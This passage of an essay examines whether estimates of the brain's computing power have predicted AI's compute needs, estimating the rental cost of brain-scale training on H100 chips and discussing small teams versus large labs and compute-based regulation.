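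The history of AI since 2019 fits this idea. Zador argued then that matching a mouse was a sensible first goal, and that human intelligence might be only a small step further. Language models instead learned to write essays and computer programs without first learning to do what a mouse does. Text may have let them skip part of evolution's work, although it's hard to say how much.

Weights are an even larger inheritance. In transfer learning, developers start a new network from one that has already learned a related task, and they do this often. A small group that downloads DeepSeek-V3, for example, gets all 671 gigabytes of its learned weights. Zador points out that animals can't do this, because everything they pass on through their genes has to fit in the genome. A child whose parent speaks four languages is born speaking none of them.

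Zador suspects that the bottleneck helps by forcing evolution to keep general rules that work in many situations and drop the specifics, whereas downloaded weights include all their specifics. The weights also don't include a child's way of learning, because text records what people concluded and not how their neurons changed along the way. Text also contains little about physical skill, since people rarely write down how they pick up a cup. Yet Zador quotes Moravec's view that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of practice at seeing and moving.

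## Whether brain estimates have predicted the cost of AI

If the brain is a good guide to how much computation intelligence takes, people who start from brain estimates should forecast AI's computing needs well. Their forecasts date back to at least 1988, so we can check some of them. Some are about how fast a machine must be to run a human-level system, and others are about how much computation it takes to train one. The table includes forecasts from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website.

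| Forecast | Figure | What it predicted | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 1e13 operations per second | Human-level AI around 2010, on a supercomputer this fast | The hardware came early, the AI didn't come |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2e16 operations per second | A $1,000 computer this fast in 2023 | Too high by a factor of at least 20 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, 2020 | about 1e28 FLOP of training, falling over time | Enough to train transformative AI | Untested, Grok 4 used far less |
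| Cannell, 2022 | about 1e25 FLOP of training | 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032 | Training runs have passed the figure, the date is open |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3e17 FLOP/s | Enough to run human-level AI | Open |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 8.3e13 FLOP/s | 75 percent chance that one RTX 4090 can run AGI | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | A 286 chip or a 1995 home computer | Enough in principle to run AGI | No date to check |

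### Machines as fast as the brain

In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to get 1e13 operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended a graph of computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), treats this as a forecast of human-level AI for about the same year. Much of his essay is imaginary dialogue, however, and Cannell dates Moravec's forecast to about 2028, which would make it too early to judge. Moravec was right about the hardware. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached 1e13 operations per second in 2008, and they probably did so several years earlier, but nobody had a program that would make one intelligent.

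Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. The RTX 4090, a top gaming card at the start of 2023, cost more than $1,000 on its own. According to Cannell's comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, it does 8.3e13 FLOP/s, or up to 1e15 on the dense blocks of numbers it handles best. That is 20 to 240 times slower than Kurzweil expected. The slow progress of home computers didn't hold back GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in a data centre and released that year.

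Metaculus users forecast a computing speed without tying it to a calendar year. In early 2023, Byrnes found that 108 forecasters gave a median of 3e17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after the first one is demonstrated, about 3,600 times the speed of an RTX 4090. What seems to be the same question, Metaculus' *how many flops for human level agi* (2019), later had a median of 1.6e17 from 126 forecasters. They were extremely unsure, putting a one-in-four chance on less than 3.5e14 and another on more than 5.4e19. The question closes in 2075.

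Byrnes suspects that some of these forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms before AGI. He also notes that the Metaculus test is much easier than doing science like von Neumann, so a huge, wasteful language model might pass it. Both he and Metaculus could then be right, but about different machines. Even 3e17 FLOP/s does not take a data centre now, since six of Nvidia's Rubin chips provide it, on paper, at 4-bit precision.

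Brain estimates seem to have predicted fairly well how much computing power it takes to run current AI. Ostrovsky put a typical chatbot response at roughly 1e14 FLOP. A model that writes one in ten seconds runs at about 1e13 FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. The match may be a coincidence, since a chatbot doesn't do everything a brain does and models that reason at length use more computation. It was a much larger error to assume that building a fast enough machine would be the hard part.

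### A lifetime of training

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the compute a person uses in a lifetime of learning, which is 6.3e23 FLOP if the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s. Her median estimate for a training run in 2020 was more than 10,000 times as much, about 1e28 FLOP, and she expected better algorithms to halve it every 3.5 years until it reached about 1e26. On that forecast, the median for 2025 is about 3.7e27 FLOP, still seven times what Grok 4 used. Developers have therefore used many times the raw lifetime figure, but not enough compute to test her adjusted estimate.

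She combined the lifetime anchor with several others, giving more weight to estimates of how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. Her forecast was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, though he doesn't blame the brain estimates. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared a later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data. The model projected that "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

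Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started from a paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to train a model to match one from 2012 fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, partly because researchers can't tune their methods directly on a system that doesn't exist yet. Epoch's data imply that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, equivalent to a halving about every eight months. Alexander argues that the classifier paper found slower progress because matching an old image classifier was an easy task with little left to improve, while frontier work still had much to improve.

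Crox's recalculation with Epoch's growth rates gives AGI in 2030. This doesn't yet show that the brain estimates were right, because 2030 is itself a forecast. Alexander also finds that the result barely changes if he drops every anchor except the one he thinks most plausible, a brain-sized system that can plan over hours to days. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, though he can't tell whether that was due to good method or luck.

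Cannell's model is simpler. He claims that the abilities of the best brains and artificial networks depend mainly on how much computation went into training them, which he calls cumulative optimization power:

*training computation = operations per step × number of steps*

In 2022 he ranked 17 examples by this measure. He put a roundworm's brain at 1e11, a honey bee's at 1e17, a raven's at 2e22, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) at 3e23 and a human brain at 1e25. He then extended the trend in training runs and predicted that between 2026 and 2032 AI would become about as capable as people.

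This forecast has held up well so far. GPT-4, which could do a far wider range of tasks than earlier models, took about 2e25 FLOP to train, close to Cannell's figure for a person. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he called such models "proto-AGI" and gave a range of 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for human-level training.

But Cannell's model is flexible enough to fit many outcomes. He thinks the brain performs 1e14 operations per second, or 1e23 over about 30 years. He then multiplies by about 100, to account for the operations a GPU wastes on silent connections, and gets 1e25. If he had used the lower figure, GPT-3 should have matched a person in 2020. He also says that enough computation doesn't guarantee intelligence, since the same 1e25 FLOP could go into a weather simulation. A training run that falls short of AGI therefore refutes him only if it used far more than 1e25 FLOP. Grok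 4 used 50 times that amount.

### A gaming PC or a 286

Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that an RTX 4090 could run his von Neumann-level AGI at human speed. The forecast doesn't cover training, and it can't be scored yet because the three years he allows for making the AGI efficient start when the method becomes widely known. He would allow less time if AGIs sped up the work, and more if only a few people knew the method. He also gives an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run the AGI at a fifth of human speed or better.

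Alexander, writing in 2026, still says nobody has invented AGI, so the three years in Byrnes's prediction haven't started. Today's large models are weak evidence for or against that prediction, because Byrnes is confident that an AGI like von Neumann needs important new ideas.

In June 2024 Byrnes kept his probabilities, although he had raised his limit on what a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the old limit but not the new one. He says his other guesses left enough margin to absorb the change. That may be so, but an AGI that needed the full 100 gigabytes would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory elsewhere in the PC.

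In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people managed it on a home computer from 1995, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years to work out how.

Byrnes could find no written argument for either remark. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to do what people do. The chip is probably also too slow to work out the missing knowledge as needed. Another critic points out that even a few operations on every pixel of a live video would be too many for it. These objections to the 286 seem strong, but they seem weaker when applied to the 1995 computer. Neither remark is about what AI will cost in the next few decades.

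### What larger training runs rule out

Nvidia's H100 chip, sold since 2022, matches Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing speed, 1e15 FLOP/s. If that estimate is right, GPT-4's training used about 30 times as much computation as a person's brain does in its first 20 years.

Developers kept increasing computation beyond that point because larger runs kept producing better systems. Grok 4's training used about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4's. If brain-scale hardware were enough with known methods, a company could have matched human abilities with a run of 6.3e23 FLOP, about twice the size of GPT-3's, but none did. A small group that bought a lifetime's worth of computation and used the standard methods of the time would have got a much weaker model.

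This conclusion is less secure if the brain is very fast. At 1e17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 6.3e25 FLOP, about the same as the estimate for GPT-5. If that figure is right, known methods may work fairly well at brain scale, and training at that scale may just be expensive. That explanation is much harder to defend at 1e13 FLOP/s, where GPT-4's training used as much compute as about 3,000 lifetimes.

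Large training runs don't rule out methods that need less computation. For some narrow tasks, methods that need less computation than the brain's clearly exist. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program can play chess far better than any person while using much less computation than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this roughly and found that such a program can have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

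Cannell's discussion of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, shows why this may not carry over to general intelligence. The rules of Go are so simple that a tiny network can learn nearly everything about the game, and most of a human brain is wasted on it. AlphaZero also played far more games in training than any person could in a lifetime, so it wasn't a faster learner. He thinks evolution and human researchers have both searched widely and found similar solutions, which makes a general method that needs vastly less compute unlikely. That is some evidence, but researchers have recently worked mostly on methods that suit large GPU clusters, so they could have missed one that doesn't.

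### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay responding to Cotra's report, Yudkowsky objects to forecasting AI from the brain's use of resources. The brain uses about 20 watts, but he considers it absurd to conclude that the first AGI will use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He argues that brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and that they use computation just as differently. In his view, people take the comparison of FLOP/s more seriously only because they know less about how a brain computes than about how it uses energy.

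In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s doesn't supply the other two, because it describes a design that evolution produced by its own methods. Yudkowsky adds that if matching an animal's computation were enough, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching a spider's sight and agility.

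Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could do the brain's work with fewer operations. Neurons are slow, so a brain can take only about 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row each second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one more easily than the reverse. Cannell replies that modern chips also get their speed from parallel work. A processor with 100 billion transistors leaves nearly all of them idle if it does one thing at a time, and the most successful AI models are highly parallel. Yudkowsky may be right in principle, but developers haven't made much use of serial speed to reduce the number of operations.

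In the essay's dialogue, a character who represents Open Philanthropy asks how Yudkowsky can know that brain estimates are too high if they are irrelevant. Yudkowsky admits that the objection is partly fair. He replies that one can learn very little about dates from the method, and that he has other reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late.

He also offers a less bad way to use the brain, for people who insist on using it. With no understanding at all, someone might have to rerun evolution, which he puts at about 1e43 operations from memory (Cotra's estimate was 1e41). With enough understanding, they might need only as much computation as one brain uses. The computation required should fall from the evolutionary figure toward the brain's as knowledge grows. Grok 4's training is already far closer to a lifetime of brain computation than to evolution, but this approach doesn't predict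 how quickly the remaining gap will close.

### Open Philanthropy's reply

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had treated Cotra's estimate as a prediction, when it was a rough upper limit on how long we should expect to wait for transformative AI. Cotra estimates when one expensive route to it becomes affordable. She says in her report that AI will come sooner if somebody finds a cheaper route first, so a better algorithm would not contradict her estimate.

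An upper limit is useful only if the compute-heavy approach would eventually work. Yudkowsky doubted this, suspecting that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's exact design would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design probably would work, given decades of refinement. Events since then favour Karnofsky, but later models also use new training methods and long private reasoning, so nobody has run Yudkowsky's exact test. Alexander finds that no change of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced the current approach by 2026.

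Karnofsky also responded to the 20-watt example. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if it had begun to match insects at about an insect's power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. The history of computers supports him. Laptops that draw about 20 watts have existed for decades, but reaching that power level did not improve AI, whereas more training computation has fairly reliably produced more capable models.

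Yudkowsky was right about the danger of not knowing how fast knowledge would grow. Cotra's forecast was most wrong about algorithmic progress, and Alexander says that correcting this alone would have brought her date very close to current expectations. Algorithmic progress could also matter more to a small group than any estimate of the brain. If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used about 800 times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime. If known methods became three times as efficient each year, they would close a gap of that size in about six years, even if nobody found out how the brain learns. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or whether people who can afford only small training runs would get the gains measured on large ones.

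## What brain-like learning would cost on digital chips

Suppose someone published a learning algorithm as good as the brain's and showed that it ran on ordinary chips. Anyone who wanted to use it would still have to pay for as much computation as a brain does in its first 20 years, however much that is. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient chip for estimating the price, because more than 30 companies rent it out by the hour.

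A well-run training job gets roughly 4e14 FLOP/s from an H100, or 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, its 20 years come to 6.3e23 FLOP, and the price follows in two steps:

- 6.3e23 FLOP ÷ 4e14 FLOP/s = 1.6e9 chip-seconds, or about 440,000 chip-hours
- 440,000 chip-hours × $2.74 = $1.2 million

The price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which reports an index of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, weighted toward high-volume rentals. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, and a small group that rents a few chips on demand may well pay closer to that.

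| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | Chip-hours for 20 years of learning | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 4,400 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| 1e14 | 44,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 1e15 | 440,000 | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| 1e17 | 44 million | $120 million | $150 million |

A group with a few million dollars to spend could afford every row except the last. By comparison, renting the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would cost about $670 million.

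If the work divides evenly among the chips, renting more of them shortens the wait without changing the bill:

| H100s rented | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23 days | 6 years | 620 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 4 hours | 18 days | 5 years |

In the middle case, 100 chips together perform 4e16 FLOP/s, 40 times the brain's rate, so they do 20 years of the brain's computation in six months.

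Electricity is a small part of the cost. With Epoch's allowances for servers and cooling, each chip draws 1,280 watts, so 440,000 chip-hours use about 560 megawatt-hours. That is 160 times what a brain uses in 20 years, but at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour it costs $56,000, less than 5 percent of the rental bill, which already includes electricity.

Rental prices matter more, and they have risen recently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand chips of every type had sold out. At $1.70, the middle case would have cost about $740,000. In Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, have agreed to pay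 up to twice their original rate. A small group therefore can't count on old chips getting cheaper, at least as long as large companies want all the computing they can get.

### What could make it more expensive

The $1.2 million figure covers arithmetic and assumes the chips have enough memory to hold the learner. Cannell objects to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* on the grounds that memory, not arithmetic, determines how many chips training needs. At one byte per synapse, that would be 1,250 H100s.

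Needing 1,250 chips doesn't have to raise the bill. If they can all be kept busy, they finish in about two weeks and the total is still 440,000 chip-hours. The trouble starts if the learner can't go that fast, because then the group pays for chips that sit idle most of the time:

| Speed of learning, compared with a child | Time to adulthood | Rent for 1,250 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 20 years | $600 million |
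| 10 times | 2 years | $60 million |
| 100 times | 10 weeks | $6 million |
| 500 times | 15 days | $1.2 million |

The cost depends on how much memory the learner needs and how far its owner can speed it up. If it needs a lot of memory and can't be sped up much, training would be too expensive for a small group, even if the brain's arithmetic is cheap to run. If Byrnes is right that the brain stores less than 100 gigabytes of useful information, speed matters only for finishing sooner. Two or three chips would hold the learner, and renting them for 20 years would cost the same $1.2 million.

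But in a June 2024 correction, Byrnes says he had been sloppy about the difference between the information a brain uses and the capacity it needs in order to learn. He now pictures the cortex as holding one model of the world that it acts on, plus a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, nearly all false, in case enough evidence gradually builds up to take one seriously. After training, an engineer could discard the failed hypotheses and keep a much smaller system. This would explain why developers of artificial networks get better results by training a large network and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Training the system would also take far more memory than running it.

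Memory bandwidth is one limit on how far the learning could be sped up. If 1e14 spikes pass through synapses each second, a learner at a child's pace already needs the memory bandwidth of about 30 H100s. The 1,250 chips could then run it only about 40 times faster than a child, and the rent would be around $14 million. At 1e13 spikes per second, they could run it about 400 times faster, and the rent would be $1.4 million. Language models get around this limit by batching. It is unclear whether a brain-like learner could do the same, since its weights might change after every moment of experience.

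The speed of real-world events also limits how fast a system can learn. A child learns what a cup does by picking it up, and a dropped cup takes the same time to fall however fast the learner runs. A parent can't hold a conversation at 500 times normal speed. The learner could get much of its experience from recordings, text and simulations, which can run faster, but somebody would have to build a simulation good enough to teach physical skills.

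Another option is to split the experience among several copies and then merge what they learn. Byrnes lists this kind of merging among the ways a machine could outdo a brain. Developers of ordinary networks do this routinely, but it may not work for a learner whose later lessons depend on earlier ones. If a hundred copies each spend ten weeks learning to count, merging them won't produce one that can do algebra.

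*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), in which Byrnes argues that a small team could build the first human-level AI, treats training time as a minor problem. He expects the new kind of AI to go from random starting weights to adult ability in perhaps a couple of weeks. He argues that nobody would wait a year for a training run when they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then do the same run quickly. This is a sensible account of what engineers would try, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

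He also guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough for both training and running, and that training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. If he means runs like GPT-4's, at 2e25 FLOP, a thousandth is 2e22 FLOP, which costs about $38,000 on rented H100s. One RTX 4090 working at its full 8.3e13 FLOP/s would take over seven years, so finishing in two weeks would take about 200 cards. A small company could buy that many, but one gaming GPU couldn't finish in "a couple of weeks" unless training took far less than 2e22 FLOP.

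The cost also depends on chip efficiency, and graphics chips are inefficient at running networks with scattered connections and mostly silent neurons. If a brain-like algorithm got only 1 percent of an H100's peak instead of 40 percent, the middle case would cost about $48 million. Cannell estimates that using a full grid of connections raises the computation a thousandfold, which would raise Byrnes's $120,000 figure to $120 million.

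Some of the brain's design may be unnecessary on a chip. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is mostly a workaround for slow neural signals, a problem chips don't have. He says an AI scientist could also do without smell, but thinks removing such extras would save perhaps a factor of two.

Even with a published algorithm, a group would have to find some things by trial and error, including the learning rates for each area and the rewards that evolution supplies to a child. If this took 20 full lifetimes, the group would spend $24 million in the middle case. It could save most of that by stopping failed runs early, since raising the system to the equivalent of a two-year-old costs only a tenth as much as a full lifetime. This works only if systems that do well at that stage reliably do well as adults.

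### What it would cost to run

A year of running costs a twentieth as much as the 20 years of learning. In the middle case that is $60,000 for a machine that never sleeps. By the hour:

| What the system needs | H100s | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | one fortieth of a chip | 7 cents |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 2.5 | $7 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 250 | $690 |
| 100 terabytes of memory | 1,250 | $3,400 |

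At $7 an hour, the system would cost less than an engineer in almost any rich country, but at $690 it would have to be much better or much faster than an engineer to be worth the price. The system in the last row would be so expensive that its owner would try hard to compress it after training, which Byrnes's account of spare hypotheses suggests might be possible.

Byrnes puts the cost of electricity at $2 an hour for a machine that draws 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times the brain's power. At that price, electricity would not be the obstacle to human-level AI on chips that some people expect, but the figure leaves out the cost of the chips. Twenty kilowatts is enough to run about 16 H100s with their servers and cooling, and renting those H100s costs about $43 an hour.

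He adds that in early 2023, anyone could rent eight A100s, the predecessor to Nvidia's H100, for less than $10 an hour. He argues that even if hardware never improved again and he had underestimated the computation tenfold, people could have as many scientists of von Neumann's ability as they liked for $10 an hour each, and that this would transform the world.

A small group might be at less of a disadvantage with brain-like systems than with language models. A company with millions of users runs a language model cheaply by batching their requests. If every copy of a brain-like system kept learning on the job, the copies would soon have different weights, and batching would no longer work. The large company would then pay about as much per copy as the small group. It could regain its advantage by freezing the weights, but the copies would lose the ability to learn new work on the job, which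 Byrnes thinks is what makes such a system valuable.

### Waiting for ordinary progress

All of this assumes that someone already has the algorithm. Continued progress in algorithms might eventually produce one that is equally good. If that progress lasts long enough, developers will be able to match Grok 4 with the computation a brain does in a lifetime, about 1/800 of what Grok 4 took.

How long that takes depends on the yearly rate of gain. Epoch's data imply a threefold gain per year, while recent estimates put it at sixfold and at 16- to 60-fold. The last range is for catching up with a level of ability that another developer has already reached.

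| Yearly gain | 8-fold gap (brain at 1e17 FLOP/s) | 800-fold gap (brain at 1e15) | 80,000-fold gap (brain at 1e13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 6.1 years | 10.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.2 years | 3.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 16-fold | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

These dates look surprisingly close. There are several reasons not to take them at face value.

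For a small group, the most important point is that many of the gains from better algorithms appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual improvements on small models and added results from other papers, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with the size of the run, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers, the kind that nearly all language models now use. Someone training a small transformer therefore gains much less efficiency from that switch than a company training a huge one.

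A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing an 800-fold gap takes 16 years instead of six. The true figure for a lifetime-sized run is probably between the two, because 6.3e23 FLOP is about twice the size of GPT-3's training run and so isn't small by the standards of those tests.

The catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold have a different weakness. A developer who is catching up can train on text that a better model wrote and copy choices that somebody else paid to test. These shortcuts can help a small group match last year's leading model, but they can't produce a kind of ability that no model has yet.

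The table is also based on the assumption that Grok 4's level is the goal. If Grok 4 can't do everything a person can, an equivalent model trained for $1.2 million would be much cheaper but might still be far less capable than a person.

In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes says that the usual story of a long series of improvements adding up to many orders of magnitude is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the trend is real, he thinks it reflects peculiarities of language models, such as their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, and he wouldn't expect a brain-like system to need the same slow series of improvements. He doesn't think language models will ever do what people do, however efficient they become. On his view, the 800-fold gap will stay open until someone finds a different algorithm, which he guesses is probably 5 to 25 years away.

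### A small team or a large laboratory

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that a small team could easily be the one to find it. His evidence is the human cortex, which has 100 million repeating units of about six layers each. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what those layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, he says, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that talks, moves and invents things. Nobody has done this, so something important about learning remains unknown.

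One objection is that companies have spent many billions on AI and would have found such a thing by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely lie undiscovered for years, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof, if there is one, could still turn out to be elegant.

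He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about how language models might develop, the same transition takes millions of person-years. At $200,000 per researcher per year, 30 person-years would cost $6 million, roughly the budget of a small start-up. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and he wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

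He gives such a low number because he thinks a brain-like system, unlike a language model, doesn't become useful early by reproducing what people have written. It has to build up its understanding from nothing, so language models do everything better until it is nearly finished. After that, he thinks, little stands in the way of a larger, faster version. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers for help with the details.

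Critics rightly find this the weakest part of his argument. An algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. Someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in 30 pages, yet researchers took years to get from the first ones to today's. Evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the cortex's algorithm probably consists of separate improvements. If there are 20 of them, a team that has found eight should have a system that works, but badly or at great expense, and would still need a long time to find the other 12.

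Byrnes answers that a system with missing parts would do nothing impressive, so nobody would notice it until it was complete. This could be true even if evolution added the parts one at a time. A modern steam engine descends from cruder engines that all ran, but someone who copies its parts in the wrong order may have nothing that moves until they fit the last one. A sudden arrival is therefore possible, but Byrnes's answer gives no particular reason to think that 30 person-years is the right number, and the history of language models suggests a larger one.

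If a half-finished version of the algorithm works but is very expensive to train, the large laboratories have a strong advantage. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime, training it would cost $1.2 billion in the middle case. Only a handful of companies could pay for that, so the first human-level system of this kind would come from a large data centre, perhaps a year or more before anybody could train one on a gaming GPU. A large laboratory could also combine the unfinished algorithm with its language models and get something useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because he thinks developers already know about the parts of the brain's method that could be added to a language model.

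Large laboratories can test more ideas as well. At $1.2 million per lifetime, a group with $3 million gets two full trials, while a company with $1 billion gets more than 800. This matters less if most of the searching happens on toy problems, where a trial costs a few dollars and good ideas are the scarce resource. Byrnes thinks the discovery will come from researchers who play with small models and publish the results. He notes that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, and that a university group with a promising algorithm might push it to human level on whatever machines it had rather than spend time making the code presentable to investors.

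The history of the transformer is fairly good evidence for a middle position. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017, after experiments that a small company could have paid for, but the companies that gained most from it were the ones that could scale it up. A small team could well discover the brain's algorithm, or a large part of it. But that team would be the first to build a human-level system only if the algorithm needed little computing power almost as soon as it worked, or if the team kept it secret. Otherwise a laboratory with 100,000 chips would read the paper and could afford to train a larger version within weeks.

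Byrnes accepts that larger systems will be more capable than smaller ones, but he still worries that a careless small group could do harm with a system as capable as von Neumann, for example by designing a pandemic. A more capable system elsewhere would prevent that only if its owners used it to protect everyone else, and he thinks they might not.

### Legal limits on computation

Governments that regulate AI by the size of training runs have assumed that dangerous systems take a lot of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. On rented H100s, 1e25 FLOP costs about $19 million, so a group with a few million dollars could not afford to reach the threshold.

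| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | Lifetime of learning | Compared with 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6.3e21 FLOP | 1,600 times smaller |
| 1e15 | 6.3e23 FLOP | 16 times smaller |
| 1e17 | 6.3e25 FLOP | 6 times larger |

The law would still partly cover the middle case. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model starts to count as general-purpose at roughly 1e23 FLOP of training compute, which brings lighter duties. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it. But somebody would have to tell the Commission that the model existed, because a run on 100 rented chips looks like thousands of other jobs.

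Byrnes expects that, once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Tracking giant data centres would then help governments only a little. He also thinks the cost of training may matter less for regulation than people assume. Even if only a few closely watched companies could afford it, the trained weights would eventually leak onto the dark web, and adapting them to a new purpose would take far less computation than the original training.

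In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest limiting the chips themselves, so that nobody could own more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. In the middle case, eight H100s would take six years to do as much computation as a brain does in childhood, so a limit like that would slow a small group down a lot. If the brain computes at only 1e13 FLOP/s, they would take 23 days, and the limit would achieve very little.

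*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post from the time of the RTX 4090, tries to work out what hardware limit would be truly safe. Its author is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, can't run a dangerous AI, because a normal human vocabulary wouldn't fit in it. The author is also almost certain that any of the world's ten fastest supercomputers could. The supercomputers are more than a trillion times as fast as the Commodore, and nobody knows where in that range the danger begins. People can also connect small computers into large ones, so the author thinks the legal limit would have to be at least a thousand times lower than the safe one.

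The post concludes that the world would need to stop making powerful chips and get rid of those it has. Stopping production would be easier, since chip factories depend on a few kinds of very specialised equipment. Collecting the existing chips would be much harder and might just create a black market. By early 2023 Nvidia had already sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs.

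If the chips are already in circulation, the remaining option is to keep the algorithm from spreading. Yudkowsky and Soares would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods. Byrnes wants human-level AI to arrive later too, but he calls regulating people who play with toy models and post the results online "a hell of an ask" and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He says campaigns against large language models may help the researchers who worry him most, because they also dislike language models and can present their own work as the safe alternative.
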